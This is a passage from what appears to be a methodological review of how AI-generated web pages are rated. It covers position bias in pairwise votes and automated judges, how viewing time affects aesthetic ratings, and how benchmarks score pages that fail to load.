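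The order in which raters see two pages could affect their ratings in several ways. Raters judge the second page against the first, so a plain bakery page may look dull after one full of photographs but clean after a cluttered one. They also learn from the first page. Someone who has just played one version of a chess game knows what to try in the second, which may make the second feel easier or expose more of its faults. A tired rater may explore the first page and skim the second, which could help either page because skimming hides both faults and strengths. Tiredness can also build up over a session, and raters who have judged hundreds of pairs may start choosing the same side whenever they can't decide.

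Loading speed can determine which page raters see first. If the right-hand page appears several seconds before the left-hand one, most raters will probably start on the right. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site for AI-written programs that shows the two results together, after both models have finished writing and both programs have run. This stops a model from gaining votes by writing code faster, but one page may still be loading large photographs when the other is complete.

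### Adding a side term to the Bradley–Terry model

To include position in the Bradley–Terry model, let d be the natural logarithm of the left-hand AI model's strength divided by the right-hand one's, so that d is 0 when they are equal. A side term b then adds the same lean to every comparison:

P(left chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

A positive b favors the left, and b = 0 gives the ordinary model back.

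Suppose two pages are equally good and b is 0.2. The left-hand page wins 55% of the votes. On the scale that DesignArena uses, whose units people often call Elo points after the chess rating system, that is worth about 35 points to a model that is always on the left. A less extreme imbalance has a smaller effect:

| How often the model is on the left | Share of votes against an equal | Apparent lead |
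|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 points |
| 60% | 51.0% | 7 points |
| 75% | 52.5% | 17 points |
| 100% | 55.0% | 35 points |

On an early WebDev Arena leaderboard published by Vichare and colleagues, an extra 35 points would have lifted the model o3-mini from 11th place to 8th.

The same 55–45 lean barely changes how often raters agree. Two raters who see the pages in the same arrangement choose the same page 50.5% of the time (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45), and two who see opposite arrangements do so 49.5% of the time. Without any lean, they would agree 50% of the time.

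The difference in agreement is also much harder to detect than the side bias itself. A study with about 800 votes on equally good pages would have an 80% chance of showing that the left-hand page wins more than half the time. To have the same chance of showing that raters agree more often when their arrangements match, it would need roughly 40,000 pairs of votes with matching arrangements and another 40,000 without. Agreement rates are therefore almost useless for judging whether a small side bias has distorted a ranking.

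This holds only for small leans, because the effect on agreement grows with the square of the lean. If 86% of raters chose whichever page was on the left, two raters would agree 76% of the time when both saw the same arrangement and 24% of the time when they saw opposite ones.

The model can also separate the effect of side from the effect of viewing order. Let o be 1 if the rater looked at the left-hand page first and −1 if the rater looked at the right-hand page first, and replace b with b + c·o, where c is the advantage of being seen first. If nearly everyone starts on the left, o is almost always 1, and researchers can estimate only the sum of b and c from the votes. To estimate them separately, researchers have to make some raters start on the right, for example by covering the left-hand page at first.

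### What human votes show

On WebDev Arena, model A won 49.7% of the votes that named a winner. If A was always on the left and the site assigned models to sides at random, b would be about −0.01, a lean of two points toward the right. The site had collected over 80,000 votes by then. If the 49.7% is based on all of them, its margin of error is less than half a percentage point, which would rule out an average lean as large as 55%.

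The even split is limited evidence against a side bias. Vichare and colleagues don't say which side A was on, and if the site assigned the labels independently of side, the split between A and B would be even whichever side voters favored. Opposite biases could also cancel out, for instance between people who read in different directions. Undecided voters could call a tie, which leaves fewer votes for a side bias to influence. UI-Bench had no tie option, so its undecided raters had to pick a side.

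Chi and colleagues do not report how their Code Arena votes split between the left and right pages, but they have released 6,390 of the votes. If the records show where each page appeared, researchers could calculate each side's share with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, small enough to detect a 55% lean easily.

Position had a very large effect in a different task. In *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), programmers saw two AI suggestions for their next lines of code, one above the other. They could press Tab to accept the top one, press Shift and Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing. When they accepted one, they chose the top one 86% of the time, even though the software ordered the two randomly and showed them at the same time.

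The researchers think this was not just a habit of pressing Tab, because programmers took a median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion and nine to accept the bottom one. But six seconds is also long enough to read the top suggestion and accept it without reading the other. The extra time before accepting the bottom suggestion was longest when the two were similar, which suggests that those programmers were comparing them. There was no such pattern for the top suggestion.

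Visitors to a voting site have come to compare pages, so they have less reason to stop at the first acceptable result than the programmers, who wanted to get on with their work. The nearly even split on WebDev Arena is consistent with this, so 86% is probably far too high an estimate for generated pages.

A direct test would show people the same pairs of pages in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a human experiment of this kind with text answers, using 15 pairs for each of 25 instructions and the same 15 pairs reversed. Choosing the same position in both orders doesn't by itself show a side bias, because someone choosing at random would do so in half of the pairs on average. An imbalance between the positions would be evidence of bias, such as choosing the first answer twice in 40% of pairs and the second answer twice in 10%.

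### What random placement fixes and what it leaves

Random placement puts every model on the left about half the time, so in a large study no model gains from its position. In UI-Bench, each tool's sites appeared in about 815 comparisons, and any leftover imbalance would typically make a difference of about one point if b were 0.2. Each site appeared in only about 27 comparisons, so by chance roughly a third of the sites would have been on the left less than 40% or more than 60% of the time. Scores for single sites are therefore less reliable than scores for tools.

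The lean also remains in each vote. Suppose one page in a pair would win 73% of votes if position had no effect (d = 1), and it is equally likely to be on either side. The table shows how often a vote identifies the better page:

| Lean between equal pages | Vote for the favored position | Vote for the other position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| 55% (b = 0.2) | 71% | 75% |
| 86%, as in *Copilot Arena* | 58% | 84% |

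When raters lean only slightly toward one position, a vote for that position is almost as informative as a vote against it, but when the lean is strong, it is not much better than a guess. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) therefore keeps only the votes in which a Copilot Arena programmer accepted the second suggestion, since people may accept the first without looking at the alternative. The remaining labels are probably more reliable, but the filter would discard about 86% of the votes. It also favors pairs in which the second suggestion was good enough to overcome the lean.

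When page positions are randomized, raters' bias toward one side mostly adds noise to the training data of a reward model that scores one page at a time, as in Chi and colleagues' work on Code Arena. The model isn't given each page's position, so it can't learn to score pages higher for being on the left, but more of its training labels are wrong.

A strong lean also shrinks the rating gaps between models. With a lean of 86%, a model that should win 73% of its comparisons would win only about 63% under random placement, and its lead would shrink from 174 points to 89. The order of the models would stay the same. Including b when fitting the ratings corrects the gaps, if the positions were recorded.

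Chi, Chen and colleagues recorded the position of each suggestion but did not adjust for it when calculating their ratings. Their best and worst models were rated about 38 points apart. If every programmer favored the top suggestion to the same degree, the true gap would be nearer 80. This estimate is rough because some programmers may have taken the top suggestion automatically while others compared the two fairly.

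### Automated judges and swapped pages

For an automated judge, position usually means which page comes first in its input. Li and colleagues tested three models from 2025, all now well behind the current ones, by giving them pairs of WebDev Arena pages in both orders. When the models simply named a winner or a tie, their verdicts were consistent for 83% to 90% of pairs. GPT-4.1's inconsistent verdicts favored whichever page came second in 15.8% of pairs and whichever came first in only 0.9%. DeepSeek-V3's favored the first page in 11.6% of pairs and the second in 4.3%, while Claude 4 Sonnet's were almost balanced. Swapping the pages changed each model's agreement with the experts by at most 0.6 percentage points. The experts had preferred the first and second pages about equally often, so swapping corrected about as many of a biased model's verdicts as it made wrong.

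These results don't indicate which position people would favor. Even for one model, the favored position could depend on the question, since DeepSeek slightly favored the second page when it scored both pages on a list of criteria. Telling the models to ignore position didn't remove the effect.

It is also unclear whether a constant b describes these judges well. In the formula, a side term affects the verdict most when two pages are close in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports a result consistent with this: when GPT-4 judged text answers, its position bias nearly disappeared if one of the two models was much stronger. But Li and colleagues found that pairs with inconsistent verdicts were no more likely to be ties than wins or losses, so their judges' position bias wasn't limited to pairs of similar quality.

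Researchers now often run automated judges in both orders and average the results, as Chi and colleagues did. *Screen2Bench* (Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule to compare AI-built copies of software screens. The judge compares two copies three times in each order, and a copy wins only if it gets a majority in both orders. Otherwise the result is a tie.

Li and colleagues used one judgment in each order and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. This lowered agreement with the experts by 1.4 to 2.7 points in five of six tests and left it almost unchanged in the other. Only 17% of the experts' labels were ties, so many of the new ties were wrong. Counting inconsistent verdicts as ties makes more sense when falsely declaring a winner is worse than missing a real one.

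## How does viewing time change the rating?

On ordinary websites, average ratings of a page's looks after half a second are usually close to those after ten seconds, although individual raters' scores may change much more. Viewing time probably matters more for live generated pages, because raters need time to find out which parts work. Nobody appears to have tested this by randomly assigning people longer or shorter viewing times for the same generated pages.

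### From 50 milliseconds to ten seconds

Much of the research follows three experiments that Gitte Lindgaard and colleagues published in 2006, which Tuch and colleagues summarize. In all three, people rated the visual appeal of website screenshots. In the first, 22 people rated 100 screenshots twice, each time after seeing the screenshot for 500 milliseconds. The average ratings for each page correlated at 0.97 between the two rounds. In the second, 31 people rated 50 screenshots after seeing each for 500 milliseconds, and later after looking for as long as they liked. The correlation was 0.98.

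In their third experiment, Lindgaard's team showed each page to one group for 50 milliseconds and to another for 500 milliseconds. *Spatial frequencies in aesthetic website evaluations* (Thielsch and Hirschfeld, 2012) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups' average ratings, while Tuch and colleagues report 0.97. Lindgaard's team concluded that people form a stable first impression within 50 milliseconds.

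*Using Ratings and Response Latencies to Evaluate the Consistency* (Tractinsky, Cokhavi and Kirschenbaum, 2004) compared ratings made after viewing a page for half a second and for ten seconds. Forty students rated 50 pages from 1 to 10, always after the shorter viewing first. The pages' average ratings at the two viewing times correlated at 0.92, and the overall average rose slightly, from 5.05 to 5.28. The researchers had picked 25 pages they considered attractive and 25 they considered unattractive, and a wide spread of quality makes a high correlation easier to get. Two versions of a page that one AI model made from the same prompt would usually be closer in quality, so a longer look could more easily change which one is rated higher.

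These early experiments also gave people more viewing time than the researchers intended. People continue to see an image for roughly 250 milliseconds after it disappears from the screen, so they may have seen a page shown for 50 milliseconds for closer to 300. Later experiments therefore used a mask, a meaningless pattern that appears immediately after the page and interrupts the lingering image.

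Thielsch and Hirschfeld used masks in an experiment with 92 students and 50 grayscale screenshots of German websites. Every student rated the whole set three times, after seeing each screenshot for 50 milliseconds, 500 milliseconds and ten seconds. The order of the viewing times varied between students. Thirty students saw normal screenshots, while the others saw versions that were blurred or reduced to fine detail. For the normal screenshots, the researchers compared the average ratings twice, once using all the ratings from the same 30 people and once using only each person's first round, so that different people supplied the ratings for each viewing time.

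| Viewing times compared | Same 30 people | Different people, about 10 per time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms and 500 ms | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 50 ms and 10 seconds | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| 500 ms and 10 seconds | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Among people seeing the pages for the first time, ratings after half a second were related to other people's ratings after ten seconds, but ratings after 50 milliseconds had no clear relation to them. Thielsch and Hirschfeld think that having the same people rate the pages repeatedly inflates the correlations in the middle column, because people try to give consistent answers and can make out more in a glimpse of a page they have seen before.

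People seem to take in the broad arrangement of light and dark areas at a glance, and to be influenced by lettering and the edges of objects only later. In the first round, the 50-millisecond ratings of normal pages correlated weakly with ratings of blurred pages (0.32) and not at all with ratings of pages reduced to fine detail (0.05). After ten seconds, the correlation was 0.53 for blurred pages and 0.76 for fine detail.

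Other attempts to repeat the early results also found weaker correlations. Lindgaard's own team got a correlation of 0.73 in 2011. Van Schaik and Ling found correlations of only 0.04 to 0.32 between ratings after half a second and after an unhurried look, but they asked different questions at the two stages.

### Simple designs and typical designs

Tuch and colleagues examined which features of a page affect ratings first. They chose homepages of companies their participants didn't know, which differed in visual complexity and in how much they looked like a typical company site. In the first experiment, 59 people saw 119 pages for 50, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds. In the second, 82 people saw 80 pages for 17, 33 or 50 milliseconds. Each person saw each page once, followed by a mask, and rated the page's beauty from 1 to 9.

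| Viewing time | Simple and typical | Simple but unusual | Complex but typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 4.89 | 4.53 | 4.37 |
| 33 ms | 4.92 | 3.84 | 4.06 |
| 50 ms | 5.23 | 4.17 | 4.25 |
| 500 ms | 5.57 | 4.18 | 4.16 |
| 1,000 ms | 5.58 | 3.91 | 4.14 |

The first three rows come from the second experiment and the last two from the first. At 17 milliseconds, complexity had about twice as large an effect as typicality (0.38 against 0.19 on an effect-size scale from 0 to 1). By 33 milliseconds, the two effects were about equal. This is probably because people can see clutter straight away but need to compare a design with sites they remember to recognize it as typical.

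Viewing time had no detectable effect on the average rating across all pages, but it did change the differences in average rating between kinds of page.

These results seem to conflict with the near-zero correlations that Thielsch and Hirschfeld found at 50 milliseconds, but both could be right. Tuch and colleagues compared large groups of pages that they had selected to be different. A glimpse may be enough to tell a cluttered page from a simple one but not to rank 50 assorted pages, particularly without color and with only about ten raters.

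The exact limit hardly matters for generated pages, because raters in the studies of generated interfaces described earlier spent from 15 seconds to several minutes on a pair. It is more relevant that ratings after half a second partly predict ratings after ten seconds, though even ten seconds is less than most of these raters took.

### Why averages look so consistent

A correlation of 0.92 or 0.97 between average ratings doesn't mean that each person gave nearly the same ratings twice. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, because one rater's unusually high score for a page tends to cancel another's unusually low one. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of this effect:

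R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of a single rater, meaning the expected correlation between two raters' scores for the same pages. R is the expected correlation between the average scores of two groups of k raters. If ρ is 0.4 and each group has 40 raters, R is 16/16.6, or 0.96.

| Raters in each group | Correlation between the group averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
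| 10 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.4 is quite weak, since one person's scores would account for only 16% of the variation in another's. The group averages would still look almost interchangeable.

The same arithmetic applies when people rate the pages twice. With 40 raters, the average ratings from the two rounds can correlate at 0.92 even if a typical person's first and second ratings correlate at only about 0.22. Tractinsky and colleagues recognized that individual consistency was a separate question but omitted those results for lack of space.

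Direct evidence on how consistently individuals rate pages is mixed. Tuch and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which 64 people judged how trustworthy 50 websites looked, twice, after 50 milliseconds each time. The averages from the two rounds were significantly correlated, but only about half the participants were consistent. In a 2011 experiment by Lindgaard's team, with 48 people and no visual masks, individuals' ratings were highly consistent, not just the averages.

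Pooling everyone's answers can also create a pattern that few individuals show. Tractinsky and colleagues reported that people rate very attractive and very unattractive pages faster than average ones. Tuch and colleagues found the same pattern in their pooled data, but when they analyzed each person separately, it fit only 18% to 28% of participants. One person gave 16 of the 58 ratings at the top end of the scale, so that person's speed strongly influenced the average there.

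The number of raters also complicates Thielsch and Hirschfeld's comparison. Their first-round averages came from about ten people per viewing time, while the full averages came from 30. If single-rater reliability were 0.1, this difference alone would lower the expected correlation from 0.77 to 0.53. Part of the drop in the correlation between half-second and ten-second ratings, from 0.83 to 0.53, may therefore come from the smaller groups rather than from removing repetition.

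How much short viewing times matter for generated pages depends on how researchers use the ratings. A leaderboard combines thousands of votes, so quick judgments of looks could give a fairly stable ranking even if individual voters were unreliable. But a reward model often learns from a single vote on each pair, so if quick votes are noisier, many of its training labels will be wrong. The high correlations between averages don't show that individual votes are reliable.

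### Does the first impression last?

In the experiment by Iten and colleagues described earlier, attractive designs had a clear advantage only when people had to decide quickly. In one task, people saw screenshots of four attractive and four unattractive pages for two seconds each and chose which to save for later. On average, they saved 1.1 more attractive pages than unattractive ones if they had a question to answer, and 1.6 more if they were just exploring. In another task, 68% of people with a question and 80% of those exploring wanted to stay on an attractive page after two seconds. For an unattractive page, the figures were 32% and 27%.

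The third task gave people up to a minute to browse pages from a list of links. Within 20 seconds, 43% of people whose first page was unattractive had left it, compared with 35% of those whose first page was attractive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whether people had a question to answer mattered more. In the same time, 53% of those who were exploring had left the first page, compared with 24% of those with a question.

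The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the first impression in the third task. Only 116 people provided data, each for one page, so the eight-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points. The earlier tasks could detect smaller effects because every person judged both attractive and unattractive pages. The researchers had also deliberately left the exact answer out of the texts, which gave people a reason to leave no matter how good the page looked.

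In an experiment on other kinds of pleasure, duration was almost unrelated to people's final judgment of beauty (correlation 0.10). For *Beauty at a glance*, Brielmann, Vale and Pelli (2017) had 21 people look at images or suck a candy for 1, 6, 15 or 30 seconds. The images included stock photographs, pictures of furniture, and pictures that the participants had chosen as movingly beautiful. Reported pleasure rose over the first few seconds and then leveled off.

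Looking at a picture of a page for an extra 20 seconds may not make people like it much more or less. But the experiment measured how strongly people responded, not whether they changed their minds about which of two images was better. It also has little bearing on live pages, where people can use the extra time to discover problems such as a menu that doesn't open.

### How time can change a vote on a live page

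Viewing time could reverse which page most raters prefer in the earlier example of a broken checkout. Raters there choose the better-looking page A with probability 0.8 before they find its fault and 0.2 afterward. Suppose the share of raters who have found the fault after t seconds is 1 − exp(−t/60), which means the average rater needs a minute to find it.

| Time with the pages | Raters who have found the fault | Votes for A | Chance that two raters agree |
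|---|---|---|---|
| First glance | 0% | 80% | 68% |
| 15 seconds | 22% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 minute | 63% | 42% | 51% |
| 3 minutes | 95% | 23% | 65% |

As viewing time increases, raters' preference changes from page A to page B, while agreement between raters falls and then recovers. If a study lets raters decide when to stop, two raters with identical taste agree only 41% of the time when one takes 15 seconds and the other takes three minutes.

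More viewing time raises agreement when a question has a right answer. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, people answered factual questions about pictures after seeing them either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, typically about two seconds. With the longer look, agreement between one participant and the majority of the others rose from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.51 when the question came after the picture, and from 0.39 to 0.63 when people knew the question in advance.

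Knowing the question improved accuracy by 5.2 percentage points when people controlled the viewing time, but by only 1.8 points when they had 80 milliseconds. Extra time with a generated page may likewise help raters more when they know what to check. On questions of taste, however, more time may just make raters more confident in opposite opinions.

### How long voters take

The Code Arena votes from Chi and colleagues are the best record of how long people spend on generated pages before choosing. The median time was 188 seconds, measured from the models' final message to the vote. This is only a rough measure of attention because it may include loading time and time spent in another browser tab, and it excludes anything the voter looked at while the models were still writing the pages.

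The researchers kept only votes that took one to ten minutes, which favors patient voters and changes which pairs of pages remain. A voter can reject an ugly or obviously broken page in a few seconds, and the filter removes that vote. People have a reason to stay longer on a game or a complicated tool, so such pages probably make up a larger share of the remaining votes than of the site's traffic. The researchers also removed ties, so the data exclude votes from people who looked for several minutes and still couldn't decide.

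Even with complete logs, comparing quick votes with slow ones doesn't isolate the effect of viewing time, because voters choose how long to look and probably take longer over close decisions. Suppose there are 1,000 votes on easy pairs, where the better page wins 90% of the time, and 1,000 on close pairs, where it wins 60% of the time. If 700 of the easy votes and 200 of the close ones take less than a minute, the better page wins 83% of the quick votes and 68% of the slow ones. Slow voters would appear to be worse judges even though viewing time had no effect on anyone's choice.

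Comparing quick and slow votes on the same pair of pages would control for how easy the pair is to judge, but not for differences between voters. Slower voters may care more about functionality or have less experience with such pages. Only assigning viewing times at random would separate the effect of time from these differences.

### How much of a recording helps to predict the vote?

Chi and colleagues also varied how much of a recording their reward models saw, using the same 3,327 pairs of games as in the test without code described earlier. They trained the models separately on the beginnings of the agent's recordings and measured how often the models predicted the human vote:

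- With only the first frame, the models matched 64.4% of the votes.
- With four frames, they matched 67.8%.
- With 26 frames, they matched 69.3%.

About 70% of the total gain came from the first three additional frames. At the nominal rate of five frames per second, four frames cover 0.6 seconds and 26 cover five seconds. These times don't match what a person would experience while playing, because the software paused each game while the agent decided what to do.

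A few frames may help so much because they are enough to show whether a game starts and responds to the controls. Later frames might add less because the agent repeats itself or doesn't get far into the game. The model may also be poor at using a long recording.

All three tests used the same human votes, each cast after at least a minute with the games. The experiment therefore measures how well the start of a recording predicts those votes. It can't show how people would have voted after less time, and they might have chosen quite differently after only five seconds of play.

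### When does viewing time start?

Ten seconds of viewing time can leave raters less time to see a page that is slower to appear. Gao, Dey and Ahammad (2017), in *Perceived Performance of Webpages In the Wild*, found that people don't necessarily wait for a page to finish loading before they judge it. They recorded the first screen of online stores' websites as it loaded and showed the videos in pairs, side by side and starting at the same moment. Visitors chose the page that seemed faster or "About the same", casting more than 40,000 valid votes on 160 pairs.

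Almost everyone waited until both pages had begun to appear, and most waited until the browser had registered at least one as loaded. Very few waited until everything on the first screen had stopped changing. Among votes that matched the majority, the median time to click was 5.7 seconds.

Loading after that point seems to have had little influence on the choice. The researchers calculated how quickly each page filled in and checked whether the majority had chosen the faster page by this measure. The majority had done so in only 53% of pairs when the calculation covered the whole loading process, but in 84% when it stopped at the time people typically clicked.

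Participants were asked about speed, which people can judge before they have seen the whole page. They might wait longer if asked which page is better designed. Many of them also came from the web performance community, so they may have paid unusual attention to loading. Still, the results suggest that on rating sites that accept a vote at any moment, some raters may vote before the last photographs load.

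Viewing time is much easier to control with stored images. Kang and colleagues checked how long images meant to appear for 80 milliseconds stayed on the screens of 100 online participants. The median was 83.9 milliseconds, and 90% of the times fell between 80.3 and 85.1. About 1% were one screen refresh too short, and 0.2% were longer than 100 milliseconds, with a maximum of 267.

A typical screen redraws the picture 60 times a second, or once every 16.7 milliseconds, so it can only show an image for a multiple of that time. The closest it can get to 80 milliseconds is five redraws, which take 83.3. Tuch and colleagues used 17, 33 and 50 milliseconds, which correspond to one, two and three redraws.

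Timing was less accurate in the laboratory, where 16% of the pictures stayed up for more than 100 milliseconds, probably because the browser was also using a webcam to record where people looked. The software also doesn't record each screen's refresh rate and can't detect a redraw that the screen skipped. Errors of this size could matter in an experiment that shows pictures for 50 milliseconds, but not when raters look for ten seconds.

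A rating site can't precisely control how long a rater sees a live page, because the time between opening and closing the page includes loading. Under a ten-second limit, a rater sees a page for nine seconds if it appears after one second, but for only four if it appears after six.

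## What should be done with pages that load badly or not at all?

A study should count a failure against an AI model if the model's own code caused it. If the rating system caused it, the researchers should fix the system and show the page again. Telling the two apart takes work, and many studies apply a single rule to every failure. They either exclude failed pages, score them as zero, allow repairs or ask raters to overlook what is missing. The choice of rule can change which model ranks first and how often raters appear to agree.

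### Four causes of failure

| Cause | Example | Same for every rater? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's code is wrong | A misplaced backslash stops the script | Usually | Count it against the model |
| The model linked to a file that never existed | An invented photo address | Yes | Count it against the model |
| An outside file has disappeared or is blocked | A stock-photo site deletes a picture | No | Show a copy saved when the model made the page |
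| The rating system failed | The server stops responding | No | Fix the system and load the page again |

Wrong code and invented links are clearly the model's fault, because the same errors would appear on any day and on nearly any computer. An invented photo address usually leaves a gap in a page that otherwise works, but an invented icon can stop the whole page from building.

Many generated pages also load files from other websites. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, the instructions for one experiment let the model load Tailwind and icons from outside servers and use photographs from a stock-photo site. If a rater's office network blocks the server that supplies Tailwind, a page can lose most of its layout and color. If the photo site deletes a picture during the study, later raters see a gap where earlier raters saw the picture. The rating system can cause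 similar differences between raters if it is overloaded on only some days.

A link the model invented and a real link that has since died can look identical months later, because the browser may get the same "not found" error for both. To tell them apart, someone has to check the links when the model writes the page. Images that a screenshot missed, or that hadn't loaded when a rater voted, can also look like failures even though the page is fine.

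If a page is meant to last, a model could fairly be expected to avoid outside files altogether, because real visitors will run into the same missing files. But the pages being compared should then be the same age, because an older model's pages will otherwise have had more time to break. The UI-Bench sites meet this condition, as Jung and colleagues generated all of them over three days in August 2025.

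### How often is the checking system at fault?

Yang and colleagues found that most of the failures in Cookie-Bench were not caused by the models' code. Thirteen AI models had answered the benchmark's 1,000 requests in two formats. In the HTML format, the model wrote the whole page as a single file. In the other, it wrote a project in React, a popular library for interactive pages, and software had to install and build the project before a browser could open it.

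In the HTML format, 856 pages (about 6.8%) failed at the installation stage, all because the checking system timed out waiting for a response. Among the React failures, 79% came from problems with the checker's file paths or from port collisions, which happen when two pages try to use the same port (a numbered channel for receiving connections) at once. The other 21% were errors in the code.

Two easily fixed mistakes accounted for most of those code errors. Google's Gemini models produced 35 of the 37 syntax errors by mishandling backslashes, which JavaScript treats as the start of a special code. Another 12 pages referenced icons that don't exist in the icon library they named. If these 49 pages were nearly all of the code errors, there were about 230 React failures. Taken at face value, the counts would suggest that models fail far more often at writing one HTML file than at writing a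 React project, even though a React project has more steps that can go wrong.

Counting the timeouts as zeros could have changed the ranking. In the HTML format, Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for second place with 78.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5.4 had 78.6. If 5% of one model's pages and 8% of another's had timed out, their scores would have differed by more than two points.

The models' code may still have caused some of the timeouts. A script with an endless loop can make a checker time out, and a page with heavy animation is more likely to time out on a busy computer. Loading all 856 pages again on an idle computer would show which ones still failed.

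### Leaving failures out

Li and colleagues filtered the WebDev Arena data from 10,501 pairs to 1,713, but failed loading explains only a small part of this drop. Removing duplicates left 6,730 pairs, and removing unsuitable requests left 2,460. The loading checks then removed 747 pairs, or 30% of those remaining. Since one bad page eliminates a pair, this means about one page in six failed the checks, if failures were independent.

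Some of those failures came from the researchers' setup, because a page that relied on a rare but real software library failed the check even if it had worked for the original voter. An AI model also rejected pages whose screenshots seemed blank or broken, and it may have made mistakes.

Excluding failed pages makes sense when the goal is to learn which of two working designs people prefer. It also keeps system faults, such as port collisions, from lowering a model's score. But it removes failures caused by the models' own mistakes too. Yang and colleagues left failed builds out of the later scoring stages, so the two Gemini models' 35 syntax errors did not lower their scores there. Those errors amount to under 2% of the two models' React pages, or about one point on the benchmark's scale.

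Excluding failures caused a different problem for Chi and colleagues. They trained their reward model only on pages that had built successfully, then used it to train another model to write websites. Some of the new websites failed, and the reward model had no experience of scoring a failure. The researchers therefore set fixed scores:

- −5 if the model submitted nothing to build
- −4.5 if the build failed
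- −4 if the test environment crashed
- −3.5 if the page built but didn't display

These scores don't come from human votes. Under the formula used to train the reward model, the gap between −3.5 and −5 would mean that people prefer a page that doesn't display to no submission 82% of the time, but both leave the voter with nothing to look at. The graded scores may still be useful in training, because they reward a model for getting closer to a working page. The −4 for a crash is harder to justify if the test environment caused it.

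The trained model's win rate was 6.7 percentage points higher than the original model's, counting only pages that built and displayed. Chi and colleagues say this understates the benefit of their method. They are right if training also made failures less common. The same calculation would overstate the benefit of a training method that made failures more common.

### Counting failures against the model

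Suppose people compare pages by models P and Q on 100 requests. Q's pages always load. P's pages fail on 20 requests but win 60% of the votes on the other 80. Whether P or Q ranks first depends on what happens to the 20 failures:

| Treatment of P's 20 failures | P wins | Q wins | P's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 48 | 32 | 70 |
| Count them all as losses | 48 | 52 | −14 |
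| Reload 16, count 4 as losses | 57.6 | 42.4 | 53 |

The last row assumes that the rating system caused 16 of the failures and that P wins 60% of the votes once those pages load. The 16 failures are about the same proportion as for the React failures in Cookie-Bench. P leads comfortably in that case, so the researchers need to know why the pages failed before they can say which model is better.

The closer the contest, the fewer failures it takes to reverse it. If P wins a share w of the votes when both pages load, and only P's pages ever fail, P falls behind once its failure rate exceeds

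1 − 0.5 / w.

For a model that wins 60% of the votes, the limit is about 17%. For one that wins 52%, it is just under 4%.

A reversal of this kind appears in results from Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *1D-Bench*, a test of how well AI models turn designs for shopping apps and similar products into working React pages. Software displays each page and scores how closely it resembles the design. The final score is

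average similarity of the pages that display × share of pages that display.

This equals the average over all the pages with each failure scored as zero. The following results are for models that had one attempt per design:

| Model | Similarity of displayed pages | Pages displayed | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4 | 90.9% | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.6 | 100.0% | 79.6 |
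| GPT-5.2 | 78.3 | 63.6% | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.3 | 94.7% | 59.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 54.0 | 6.8% | 3.7 |

Claude ranks first if failed pages are excluded and second if they are included. GPT-5.2 scores 16 points higher than Qwen3-VL on the pages that displayed, but nine points lower in the final score.

The benchmark contains 204 designs, but the published percentages don't fit that number. For every model except Qwen3-VL, they fit 44 designs. If 44 is correct, Claude lost first place because four of its pages failed. If faults in the testing setup caused three of those failures, and the pages would otherwise have matched their designs as well as Claude's others did, Claude and Gemini should have been almost level. The setup used fixed versions of every software library, which prevents later updates from breaking a page, but it also counted a page as failed if it didn't produce a valid screenshot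 within a time limit.

Zero is a reasonable score for a page that gives its user nothing, but it is a judgment call. Xu and colleagues had 20 people rank pairs of pages from 50 of the designs and found that their preferences tracked the similarity scores. All of those pages had displayed, so the result doesn't show how people would weigh the risk of a blank page against a better design.

How much a failed page affects the overall result also depends on the type of rating. A blank page loses one vote in a pairwise comparison, the same as a page slightly worse than its rival, but a zero lowers an average score much more than a mediocre page does.

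### Letting the model try again

Repairs keep more pages in a study, but they can hide how unreliable a tool is. UI-Bench allowed two attempts per brief and two repairs per attempt, so each tool had up to six chances to produce a page that displayed. A tool that failed half the time, independently on each chance, would still succeed on 98% of the briefs. Real failures are probably less independent, because a tool that misdiagnoses an error may keep repeating it.

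Jung and colleagues call their rules lenient and report that every tool eventually produced a working site, though some, including Same.new, stalled while generating. Their leaderboard lists each tool's rating and win rate but not how many tries it needed, which might also matter to a designer choosing a tool.

The shopping-app results show that giving a model more attempts can greatly improve its results. In another test, Xu and colleagues let the models revise their pages over several rounds. If a page failed to display, the model received the error messages. If it displayed, the model received a score and a picture of where the page differed from the design. GPT-5.2's share of displayed pages rose from 63.6% to 93.2%, while GLM-4.6V's stayed at 6.8%. GPT-5.2's final score rose from 49.8 to 79.1, 1.3 points behind the leader.

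Studies that allow repairs measure something different from studies that don't, and both can be useful. Allowing repairs makes sense when evaluating a product whose users can ask for a fix and wait for it. If a system builds a page on the spot to answer a question, it makes more sense to rate a single attempt, because the user may leave instead of asking for a fix.

### Asking raters to overlook missing images

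In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, participants were told to ignore images that didn't load and to treat flawed screens as starting points they would need to fix. This keeps every pair in the study and is meant to stop a missing image from counting against a good layout. But the study didn't test whether participants followed the instruction.

The instruction to ignore missing images may be difficult to follow. If a dark photograph behind white text fails to load, the text becomes unreadable against the white background, and the rater can't tell whether it would have been clear. Raters may also imagine different pictures in the gap, which adds disagreement that looks like a difference in taste. Imagery was also among the things participants disagreed about when they explained their choices, so the instruction asked them to set aside something they cared about.

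Automated judges still showed position bias when Li and colleagues told them to ignore position, which is some indirect evidence that telling human raters to ignore loading failures may not work. But people may be better or worse than automated judges at following such instructions, and a missing photograph is much more noticeable than a page's position.

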